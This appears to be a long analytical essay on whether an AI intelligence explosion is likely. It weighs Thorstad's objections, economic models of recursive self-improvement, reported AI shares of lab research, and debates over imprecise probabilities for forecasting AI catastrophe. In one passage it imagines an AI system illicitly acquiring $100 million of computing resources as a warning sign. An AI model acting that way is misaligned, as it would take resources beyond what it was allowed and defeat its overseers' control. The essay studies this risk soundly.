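The chip figures are less discouraging if we compare the growth in research effort with the growth in capacity. A doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies capacity about three million times. Effort doubled roughly four times while capacity doubled more than 21 times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of capacity. If the chips did the research, and research effort rose in step with their capacity, each doubling of capacity would supply enough effort for about five more. Progress would then keep accelerating even as ideas got harder to find, so diminishing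 returns make an explosion harder but don't rule it out.

**Intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power.** This is Thorstad's best answer to the chip calculation. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

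Together with the chip industry's record, this gives a condition for the loop to run away. If doubling effort yields five doublings of capacity, 1 per cent more capacity must add more than about 0.2 per cent to research effort. It is hard to say whether machines would meet this condition, partly because what counts as "linear" depends on the scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

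Thorstad invited believers to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. One candidate now comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a system fails at it half the time. That length has doubled repeatedly, but a system that can do tasks twice as long may not be twice as intelligent.

**Bottlenecks.** If machines could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process would become at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects some steps to be hard to speed up, such as mining materials, building factories and generating power, and some algorithms may already be close to the best possible. He concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion. He is right that a bottleneck would prevent unlimited growth, but a tenfold speed-up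 would still fit 40 years of research into four, well within the life of the planner's pension scheme.

The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, the factories that make them cost billions of dollars, and circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. Limits like these ensure that growth in computing power will eventually slow, but we can't infer from them how intelligent machines will be by then. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits at least human-level intelligence at that power, and nobody has shown that evolution came near the maximum.

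### How low a credence the objections justify

Thorstad then asks whether the leading defences of the singularity hypothesis overcome these objections. Chalmers argued that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As support, he contrasted Turing, who helped create the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important.

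Thorstad answers that one case from the earliest days of computing, when easy improvements were still available, can't show that the relationship would hold through many rounds of improvement. He also objects that intelligence is not the same as a talent for design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to do what he did.

Bostrom's argument of 2014 has more detail. He divides the design effort that goes into a machine, which he calls optimisation power, by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance:

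rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

If effort rises in step with intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom supposes that difficulty falls as intelligence rises. He asks readers to imagine that capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad decisively rebuts this appeal to history by pointing out that the historical doubling was in hardware, not intelligence, and that effort rose 18-fold.

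Thorstad draws conclusions of different strengths. He says that we should not place substantial confidence in the singularity hypothesis, that a low credence is appropriate until its supporters meet their burden of proof, and at one point that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom support only the first claim, because a hypothesis can be true even when the arguments for it are bad. Bottlenecks, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and weak returns to computing power are positive reasons for a lower credence, but they do not show how low it should be, and Thorstad gives no number.

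The number matters to a planner. Suppose she starts with a credence of one in a thousand that an explosion is coming, then sees evidence that is 100 times as likely if it is coming as if it is not. Her credence rises to about 9 per cent. Thorstad could fairly call that low. Yet if an explosion would transform the economy, 9 per cent is ample reason to buy the £1 million precaution from the earlier example, which is worth its price at any probability above 1 per cent.

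Thorstad argues only against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. He says weaker claims about AI and the economy are contentious but merit serious consideration. Machines that only matched people at most kinds of work could upset a pension scheme without any such growth. A reader can therefore accept all of his objections and still give a transformed economy a substantial probability.

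### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Thorstad's case concerns a feedback loop that researchers can now try to measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* defends taking Good's thesis seriously. It identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a machine gains by using the intelligence it already has to improve itself.

The most striking figures come from AI companies measuring their own products. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, Anthropic said that in August 2026 its systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development while people supervised only the general direction. The share had been about 1 per cent early in the year. OpenAI reported in September that its systems regularly completed research tasks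 that would take its staff days.

The share of research that machines do also doesn't directly measure how much they speed it up. If machines did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out how strong the loop would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable system with half the computing power. Past discoveries affect the next ones in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is to find, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps researchers find it. Progress accelerates by itself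 if

direct effect + (effect of AI capability on discovery × effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. The direct effect is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, and Thorstad's figures on drugs, crops and chips are evidence about this effect. If the direct effect were 0.4, the loop through AI would have to contribute more than 0.6 for the total to exceed 1, and we can't tell whether it does from industries that have no such loop.

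The economists estimated the loop's strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into a single score. They calculated that the acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the actual gain per point has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, or about 0.6 of what is needed. An improvement therefore eventually leads to a further 0.6 of an improvement, which leads to another 0.36, and so on. The total approaches 2.5 times the original improvement, so the loop gives progress a large boost but does not sustain the acceleration.

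The threshold of 15 per cent is itself uncertain. It assumes that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, and that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. If efficiency grows by a factor of a each year and effort by a factor of r, the required gain is

1 / (6.5 × ln a / ln r)

where 6.5 is the estimated elasticity of AI capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. Estimates of a range from 1.5 to 10, depending on what researchers count. Effort may also be growing faster than the economists assumed. They note OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. The table shows what other values would imply.

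| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 31% |
| 10-fold | 9-fold | 15% |

With tenfold growth in efficiency and threefold growth in effort, the observed 9 per cent would already be enough for the loop to sustain itself. That figure is also uncertain. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview puts the figure at about four times. Cunningham and colleagues find such gains hard to interpret but think the upward trend is clear. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining now but could become so in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot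 rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam says he thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. He estimates it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the economists' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. He admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

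*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on Noahpinion, the economics blog that published Naam's essay, sums up his reasons: AI can automate only short stretches of research, returns diminish, further acceleration needs exponentially more money and computing power, and progress shows no sign of speeding up yet.

The same post quotes evidence on the other side. METR researchers who studied Anthropic's progress guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of its current acceleration. They relied on unpublished data and Anthropic's own index of capability, so outsiders can't easily check the guess. Even if it is right, the acceleration may not sustain itself, because a useful tool can raise the pace of research once without raising it further. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably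 more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

Watching the pace of progress may not settle the dispute. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When this number is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid while the number is still below 1. Naam's observation that progress has not yet sped up is therefore weak evidence against a self-sustaining loop, and rapid progress at Anthropic is weak evidence for one.

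An acceleration could also begin and then run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many observers think such agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. If that continues, progress may jump while the easy discoveries last and then slow down. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, even the best engineer can only double the speed of software that already uses half of a chip's capacity.

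Computing power could also become a bottleneck. Developers have increased the computing power used in training by four to five times a year since 2010, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of electricity or capital may stop this growth.

Many people who fear an explosion accept these obstacles. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft warned in 2026 that years of AI progress might fit into months or less. They argued that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced systems. But according to InfoCom, they also said that limited hardware, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns could slow or prevent this acceleration. Thorstad raised similar obstacles, so much of the remaining disagreement is about how large they are.

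### From faster research to a transformed economy

The pension planner cares about wages and savings, and faster AI research might hardly affect them for some time. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce everything else. A machine that proposes a faster algorithm can test it at once. Many other kinds of work take much longer to check, so machines may improve at them more slowly. AI research could then keep speeding itself up without a matching acceleration in the economy. Reed similarly argues that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence.

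The economic data so far fit this picture. The economists cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. These answers reflect experience with earlier systems and forecasts for only three years, so they are much less useful for planning 40 years ahead than for preparing next year's budget.

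The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is among the best-known sceptics about sudden change. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and that people should expect AI to amplify what they can do. But he thinks this view of AI is right "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and he says people should take recursive self-improvement seriously as a possible cause.

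## The case against putting a single number on the unknown

Bostrom thinks a radical future deserves a non-trivial probability, and Thorstad thinks an intelligence explosion deserves a low one. A third view is that people know too little to justify either probability, so they should not pick a single number.

The philosopher Adam Elga rejects this view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), but he gives an example that shows its appeal. He imagines a stranger in the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? Answers of 18, 54 and 91 per cent all seem groundless, and a cleverer person with the same evidence would do no better. You also know almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but in that case 50 per cent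 is clearly the right answer.

The pension planner's question about a transformed economy is more like the question about the bag. Keynes wrote that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" for several economic questions, including the price of copper 20 years ahead and the social position of wealth owners some decades later.

### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability functions that represents a belief too vague for one number. Each function gives a precise probability to every claim under discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion that the evidence allows.

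Suppose the members of the planner's committee give a transformed economy probabilities ranging from 1 to 30 per cent. They all think it is less likely than heads on a fair coin, so the planner does too. They disagree about whether it is more likely than drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten, so she has no opinion on that comparison.

Having no opinion is different from having a credence of one half. If you have watched a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses, you have good reason for a credence of 0.5 in heads. If you know nothing about how a coin is weighted, a credal set containing every value from 0 to 1 can represent your ignorance.

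Being indifferent between two bets and being unable to compare them can lead to different choices. Someone who is indifferent between winning £10 on heads and winning £10 on tails will prefer heads if its prize rises by a penny. Someone who can't compare a bet on toothpaste with a bet on another jellyfish will probably still be unable to compare them if one prize rises by a penny.

Defenders of single numbers reply that their view can also represent the difference, because a credence of 0.5 based on 100 tosses is much firmer than one based on ignorance. But this doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the familiar coin, since both bets have the same expected value.

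Each committee member updates separately on new evidence. Suppose the planner finds evidence that is ten times as likely if a transformation is coming as it would be otherwise. The lowest credence rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and the highest from 30 per cent to about 81 per cent. She has learned something, although the members still disagree widely.

If she had started with every value from 0 to 1, she would have learned nothing, because the updated credences would still cover the whole range. Philosophers call this belief inertia. To avoid it, she has to exclude some extreme opinions before the evidence comes in, but if she is completely ignorant, she has no basis for choosing which ones.

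### Choosing when the committee disagrees

Suppose preparing for a transformed economy costs 5 and prevents a loss of 50. If the planner doesn't prepare, her expected loss is 50 times the probability of a transformation. That probability ranges from 1 to 30 per cent, so her expected loss ranges from 0.5 to 15. The two options break even at 10 per cent, so some members would prepare and others would not.

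Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* sets out the main rules philosophers have proposed for such cases. The table applies three of them, along with a rule that uses the midpoint of the range.

| Rule | Loss if she prepares | Expected loss if she does not | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best worst case (Γ-maximin) | 5 | 15 | Prepare |
| Choose the best best case (Γ-maximax) | 5 | 0.5 | Do not prepare |
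| Use the midpoint, 15.5% | 5 | 7.75 | Prepare |
| Exclude only options beaten under every probability (maximality) | 5 | 0.5 to 15 | Either |

Troffaes, in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, describes the worst-case rule as a game against nature, in which nature picks the probabilities that hurt the player most. The rule gives the most worried member all the influence, so the planner would have to prepare even if 99 members put the probability at one in a million and only one put it at 11 per cent.

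Maximality lets her either prepare or not. But if the credences ran only from 1 to 9 per cent, not preparing would have the higher expected value on every one of them, and maximality would rule out preparing.

A stricter rule, E-admissibility, permits an option only if at least one member ranks it best. It agrees with maximality about the planner's original choice, but the two can differ when she has a third option. Suppose she can pay 3 to halve the loss. A member with a credence of 5 per cent ranks this above full preparation, and one with a credence of 15 per cent ranks it above doing nothing, so maximality permits it. But no member ranks it best of the three, so E-admissibility excludes it. A planner considering a compromise should check whether any member ranks it best.

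People's choices often fit the worst-case rule. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities can explain both preferences, since preferring red implies that red is more likely than blue, and preferring "not red" implies that it is less likely. The worst-case rule explains both, because it compares the lowest possible chance of winning each bet. That chance is one in three for red and zero for blue, and two in three for "not red" and one in three for "not blue".

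This shows that the rule describes some people's choices, but not that those choices are wise. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people may be acting on a habit of suspicion that is useful elsewhere, because anyone who offers a bet may have rigged the odds.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that credal sets fail because nobody can say how a rational person should act on them. Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow ranges from 10 to 80 per cent, and you care only about money. He offers you two bets, one straight after the other, and explains the whole arrangement beforehand:

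- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it stays dry.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry.

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whatever the weather, so Elga thinks it irrational to refuse both. A person with a single credence p in rain will never refuse both, because at least one bet has a positive expected value whatever p is. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is positive if p is below 0.6, and Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 0.4.

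With your credal set, the expected value of Bet A ranges from −5 to 12.5, and that of Bet B from −7.5 to 10. If you apply maximality to each bet in turn, you may refuse both. The planner could make the same mistake by turning down one investment that pays off only if the economy stays as it is, and then another that pays off only if it changes, even though the two together would have guaranteed a profit.

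A defender of credal sets could use the midpoint of the range, 45 per cent, and take both bets. But evidence too thin to justify a credence of exactly 45 per cent is also too thin to justify valuing a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. The defender could instead say that refusing Bet A narrows your credence to between 60 and 80 per cent, so you then accept Bet B. Elga objects that refusing a bet gives you no evidence about the weather.

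It seems more natural to judge the two bets as a package, as a commenter suggested in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. Elga had anticipated this with the example of Sally, who also cares only about money. By the time she considers Bet B, she has already decided on Bet A. Bet B would have the same consequences for her if nobody had ever mentioned Bet A, so he thinks she can't be rationally required to take it in one case and free to refuse it in the other.

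The worst-case rule escapes the argument, as Sahlin and Weirich maintained in *Unsharp sharpness*. Someone who follows the rule can look ahead and see that if she takes Bet A, she will also take Bet B, because a certain $5 is better than a worst-case expected loss of $5 on Bet A alone. If she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B, because its worst case is an expected loss of $7.50. She therefore takes Bet A, since taking it leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing. Chandler proved that the rule never leads to two refusals if the person knows that her beliefs about the weather will stay the same, that she will choose rationally later and that she will remember her first choice. He also proved that maximality and E-admissibility can lead to two refusals even under these conditions.

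Elga (2012) conceded the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* but noted that the worst-case rule sometimes makes people pay to avoid relevant information. A puzzle by the philosopher Roger White can be adapted to show how. A friend picks a claim you know nothing about. He writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He then paints over the marks that show which side is heads and tosses the coin.

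Before you look at the coin, your credence in heads is 0.5, and a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails has an expected value of $2.50. If you look and see the claim on top, the coin has landed heads only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads ranges from 0 to 1. The same happens if you see the denial. Under the worst-case rule, you would then refuse the bet, so it would be worth paying up to $2.50 beforehand to avoid looking.

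Other critics reject Elga's demands. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and they defend rules that permit a person to refuse both bets. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the problem disappears if an imprecise credence is a case of vagueness, like the lack of a sharp boundary between bald and not bald. On one version of this idea, a person must do whatever every way of making her credence precise would require. She must then take at least one bet, though nothing determines which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if credal sets made it hard to choose well, they could still describe belief accurately.

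Elga's argument is a good reason not to apply a permissive rule to one decision at a time. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't support giving radical futures a high or a low probability. He says only that a rational person's credence must be precise, and he allows that different people might rationally reach different precise credences from the same evidence.

### Numbers as a basis for public policy

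A government also has to justify its number to the people burdened by policies based on it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no published estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI can be justified in this way. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise. But they hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom, such as the freedom to release AI models openly, based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic in three ways, and all three fail for this risk.

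One way to estimate a probability is induction from past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and a different choice of comparison group might change the figure by 20 per cent. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has defended the method even for unusual political events. Greece leaving the euro would have been unprecedented, but forecasters could compare it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far more unusual than such events. They say comparisons with animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them.

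A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur and how much damage they would do. For AI, some forecasters assume that human-level machines will need about as much computation as the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much less reliable than anything in the asteroid model, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of such machines.

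That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. Among superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, the median was 0.38 per cent, and three-quarters gave 1 per cent or less.

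Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we couldn't judge whom to trust on far-fetched scenarios from forecasters' records on other questions. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, we would need about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling them apart with a standard scoring rule.

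That figure depends heavily on the set-up. Only one event in a hundred is rare enough for the forecasters to disagree about, and they face different events, so chance outweighs the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, all about events rarer than 1 per cent, about a thousand questions would usually be enough to tell them apart. So overestimates of rare events can in principle be detected if there are many comparable events to score. There is no such series for extinction from AI, so the argument from track records depends on the earlier point about comparison groups.

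Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who find AI alarming are more likely to study its risks. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

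A reader commented beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, the essay has little basis for its claim that restrictions would probably increase it, and that policies should also do well if the risk is high. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities can help policymakers even on questions like these. One advantage, according to a summary of her piece, is that explicit forecasts show over time who predicts AI progress accurately. That helps with events that occur soon enough to score, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasting such milestones.

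How reliable an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. A precaution that would prevent a loss of 50 from the risk in the tournament breaks even at a probability of 10 per cent if it costs 5. The middle half of the AI experts would disagree with one another about taking it, and at least three-quarters of the superforecasters would advise against it. If the precaution costs 0.1, it breaks even at 0.2 per cent, and at least three-quarters of the experts and half of the superforecasters would support it, despite the large differences between their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against expensive policies such as halting AI development, which are also the policies they most want to prevent.

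Another reader supported them by contrasting AI with asteroids. The chance of an asteroid strike is well defined if nobody acts to prevent it, so policymakers can compare it with the chance if they do act. But companies make AI systems more controllable as a normal part of building products, so it is unclear what "no prevention" would mean for AI. Two forecasters who both say 3 per cent may therefore be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

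### Non-canonical probabilities

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would face part of this problem. The post calls a probability canonical if, given the available evidence, it is about the same under every reasonable scientific framework. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical, although nobody has seen one, because observations of orbits lead everyone to a similar figure. The post holds that the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe from AI is non-canonical, because the evidence does little to change people's differing initial estimates.

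A framework here works like a programming language, in which some theories are short to state and others are long. A standard way of setting priors halves a theory's probability for each extra binary digit (bit) needed to state it. Suppose one group of theories puts the risk of catastrophe at 50 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. If the high-risk theories are 5 bits shorter in one framework, they start with odds of 32 to 1 in their favour, and the overall risk is about 49 per cent. If they are 5 bits longer in another framework, the odds are reversed and the overall risk is about 2.5 per cent.

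If both groups of theories predict the history of AI so far equally well, that history can't bring the two figures closer together, as evidence ordinarily would. New events may even widen the gap. The post gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that discovers many unknown security flaws in software. People using one framework would see this as proof that AI capabilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, while people using the other would see it as a warning that will prompt governments to act.

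The post goes too far when it says that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged. If the risk of catastrophe were 5 per cent every year, the chance of surviving 50 years would be 7.7 per cent. Setting aside the anthropic shadow, 50 safe years would therefore favour a no-risk theory over this one by 13 to 1. Safe years are not evidence against a theory only if it places the danger later, for instance when machines pass some level of ability. Many worried people believe such a theory, so the post's argument does apply to much of the actual dispute, but the fact that the catastrophe is unprecedented is not enough to support it.

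Vague definitions also make forecasts hard to compare. Bostrom's definition of existential disaster includes permanent losses of potential, but no finite simulation of the future can establish that a loss is permanent, since recovery might come just after the simulation stops. Any workable test therefore misclassifies some futures, and forecasters who use different tests are estimating the probabilities of different events.

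As a remedy, the post suggests that people with rival estimates agree in advance on an early sign and what it would mean. For example, they might agree that an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources should raise everyone's estimate. Evidence about such signs could then bring their estimates closer together.

None of this shows that an individual can't have a precise credence. Two people could each have one, as Elga requires, and differ only because their frameworks differ, but neither could honestly present her number as what the evidence shows.

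### Whether refusing a number avoids a commitment

The planner still has to decide whether to prepare. If she doesn't, she acts like someone who puts the probability of a transformation below 10 per cent. But her choice doesn't show that she has such a probability in mind. Her trustees may forbid her to spend members' money on risks she can't document, much as a jury must acquit a defendant it considers only probably guilty. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a similar rule for governments. Such a rule needs its own justification, because it leaves people exposed to a danger that some of them would pay to reduce.

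A planner who uses a credal set still has to decide where the range of probabilities ends. Lowering the top from 30 to 9 per cent would reverse the worst-case rule's recommendation. She could avoid the decision by admitting every probability from 0 to 1, but then no evidence would narrow the range, and under the worst-case rule she would have to pay almost 50 for protection. Maximality doesn't require her to buy protection, but it leaves the choice to habit or to whoever controls the budget, and in most organisations that means doing nothing.

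The planner can make her commitment visible without claiming a precision she doesn't have. She can tell her trustees that preparing is worthwhile if the probability is above 10 per cent, say which side of that line she is acting on, and give her reasons. The post on non-canonical probabilities notes that Bostrom did something similar in a recent paper on when to build superintelligence, working out the best policy for risks from 1 to 99 per cent instead of settling on one figure.

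## Whether ignorance can fix a starting probability

A planner who tells her trustees that preparing for a singularity is worthwhile if its probability is above 10 per cent still has to say whether it is. She has no earlier singularities to count, so she needs another basis for her prior. Several writers have tried to derive one from very little knowledge. Their estimates range from a fraction of 1 per cent to more than 70 per cent, mostly because of choices people make before they calculate anything.

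### Equal shares for each possibility

The simplest method is the principle of indifference. If there are n possibilities and nothing favours one over another, each gets a probability of 1/n. This works well for a shuffled pack of cards, where each card has a 1 in 52 chance of being on top. A singularity will either happen or not, so on this principle its probability is 1/2.

Unlike a pack of 52 cards, the future doesn't come divided into similar parts, so if probability is split equally among scenarios, each one's share depends on how someone divides the future. Using Bostrom's four families of futures would give posthumanity, the radical change in the human condition that he thinks technology may bring, a probability of 1/4. The table shows the probabilities that other divisions would give.

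| How someone divides the future | Possibilities | Share for posthumanity |
|---|---|---|
| Posthumanity or anything else | 2 | 50% |
| Extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau, posthumanity | 4 | 25% |
| The same four, with separate plateaus at today's level and at a higher one | 5 | 20% |
| The same five, with separate sudden and gradual routes to posthumanity | 6 | 33% |

Splitting the plateau lowers posthumanity's share and splitting posthumanity raises it, although neither change adds any information about the world.

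Bostrom does not use this rule. He judges each family by argument, not by counting. He asks people to give some credence to several possible dates for human-level machines, but he doesn't ask that the credences be equal.

The rule can also contradict itself. Someone who reasons that "it will happen or it won't" gives a probability of 1/2 both to a singularity by 2060 and to one by 2100, which leaves no chance of one between those dates.

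The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which accompany an online tool for forecasting AI, reject this reasoning. People have no scientific data on whether humans will colonise Mars, but they can tell that humans are more likely to colonise Mars than Neptune. A colony of badgers on Neptune is less likely still, and badgers building baseball stadiums there is the least likely. Anyone who can rank these cases knows something relevant, even if it comes only from trends, imperfect analogies and theory.

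Spreading belief evenly over the possible probabilities doesn't solve the problem. In *[Draft] The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that our world is a simulation whose makers will switch it off. The cosmologist says he doesn't know. When pressed for numbers, he says the probability could be anything from 1 in 10^100 upwards, and gives a 1 per cent chance to each of the hundred tenfold ranges between that and certainty. The journalist then reports that the cosmologist puts the risk at 1 in 230.

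The arithmetic is correct. If someone spreads a probability evenly over orders of magnitude from x to 1, its average is

(1 − x) / ln(1/x)

which is about 1/230 when x is 10^−100. Nine-tenths of that average comes from the top range, between 10 and 100 per cent. But the cosmologist had no particular reason to start at 1 in 10^100. If he had started at 1 in 10^10, the answer would have been 1 in 23, and if he had started at 1 in 10^1,000, it would have been about 1 in 2,300. The earlier example about timing had a similar weakness, because the result depended heavily on the earliest date that someone allowed.

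A commenter on the post pointed out that the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice among statisticians for representing ignorance, would have given 1/2. But the commenter thought the cosmologist was not really ignorant. He knew that most things that could be true are not, which is a reason for a very low probability. He also knew of a specific argument that we live in a simulation, and that was a reason to raise it. His difficulty was that there is no standard way to turn the strength of an argument into a number.

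The same is true of the singularity. People disagree about how to weigh Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, Thorstad's objections to it and some measurements of how much AI speeds up research, but these still give them something to base a probability on.

### Whether both outcomes need a positive probability

The philosopher David Kinney disputes even the assumption that each broad outcome must have some probability above zero, which is weaker than assuming equal shares. In *Longtermism and computational complexity*, he represents a person's theory of the world as a network of claims, in which the probability of each claim depends on certain others. Cooper proved in 1990 that it is "NP-hard" to work out whether a given claim in such a network has a probability above zero. If most experts are right about an open question in mathematics, no method can work this out for every network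 without becoming hopelessly slow on some large ones.

A person may therefore be unable to find out whether her beliefs rule out a particular catastrophe. If she gives it a positive probability anyway, she may be contradicting herself, with no practical way to discover it.

A reader replied that by 2100, AI will either have caused human extinction or not. The reader thought it absurd not to give both outcomes a positive probability, just as a forecaster gives both candidates in an election some chance of winning.

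Kinney answered with the example of a fair coin tossed infinitely many times. Every possible series of tosses has either infinitely many heads or only finitely many. In the second case, every toss after some point must land tails, and the probability of that is zero. So dividing the possibilities into two groups doesn't guarantee that both have a positive probability. He thinks elections are different because we understand how votes produce a winner, whereas we have no comparable understanding of advanced AI.

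Kinney's example shows that two outcomes need not both have a positive probability. But assigning zero in his example depends on knowing everything relevant about the coins. Nobody has such knowledge about AI, and Kinney says only that we don't know whether a superintelligence that threatens humanity is physically possible. His example therefore gives us no reason to assign such a superintelligence a probability of zero.

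The computational result also counts only weakly against actual forecasts because, as another reader observed, forecasters don't use models that are too complex to calculate with. Kinney accepts that simple networks are manageable but doubts that they describe intelligence well enough to justify a costly decision. He would rather researchers built models and tested them against data, as climate scientists do. That is reasonable, but it concerns the quality of the evidence rather than whether a probability can be positive. Knowing that a probability is positive is of little use to a planner anyway, because one in 10^50 is positive and would not change any ordinary plan.

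### Nielsen's three conditional probabilities

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, starts from what people would have to know to justify an extreme opinion. He divides Vinge's scenario into three steps:

- **A:** people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- **B:** those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence until they far surpass people.
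- **C:** the result transforms the world so completely that the human era ends.

Since C requires B and B requires A, the probability of a singularity is

p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

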